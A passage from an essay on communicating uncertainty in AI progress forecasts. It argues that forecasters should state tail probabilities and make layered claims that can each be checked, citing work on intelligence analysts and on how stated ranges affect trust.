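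Qualifications can also obscure a warning. Kwa's note lists its limitations at length before stating the conclusions Kwa still defends, so a hurried official could conclude that the trend itself was in doubt. The risk is greater when an early date would be dangerous, because an official who waits for the central date may act too late. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report the tails of a distribution because an improbable outcome can still have severe consequences. A forecaster worried about early automation of AI research should open with the chance that it happens by the end of 2027, then explain the estimate.

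Layered statements can also look evasive. If someone says that the trend is real, the rate uncertain, the date conditional and the relevance to jobs unclear, they may seem to be avoiding any claim that could prove wrong. That suspicion is sometimes fair. Dhami (2018) cites research on Canadian intelligence analysts who avoided numerical probabilities partly because managers could use the numbers to score the analysts' performance. The analysts also worried that numbers would suggest false precision. ODNI tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong."

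A layered report with numbers is easier to score than a bold headline, because each claim can be proved wrong separately. If the doubling time turns out to be eight months, the rate claim was wrong. If AI systems reach a one-month horizon on time but companies still can't hand over month-long projects to them by 2031, the forecaster underestimated the transfer gap. "AI will transform work within a few years" can't be proved wrong in either of these ways. Ranges also reduce trust only slightly, judging by experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, in which vague verbal warnings reduced it more.

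Some layered reports are evasive. A range from three months to five years of work may be honest, but a planner can do very little with it. If a forecast depends on a condition with no stated probability, the forecaster can take credit if the date is right and blame the condition if it is wrong. Before publishing, a forecaster can ask whether two people who disagree about AI could agree, at the end of 2028, on which sentences had turned out to be true.
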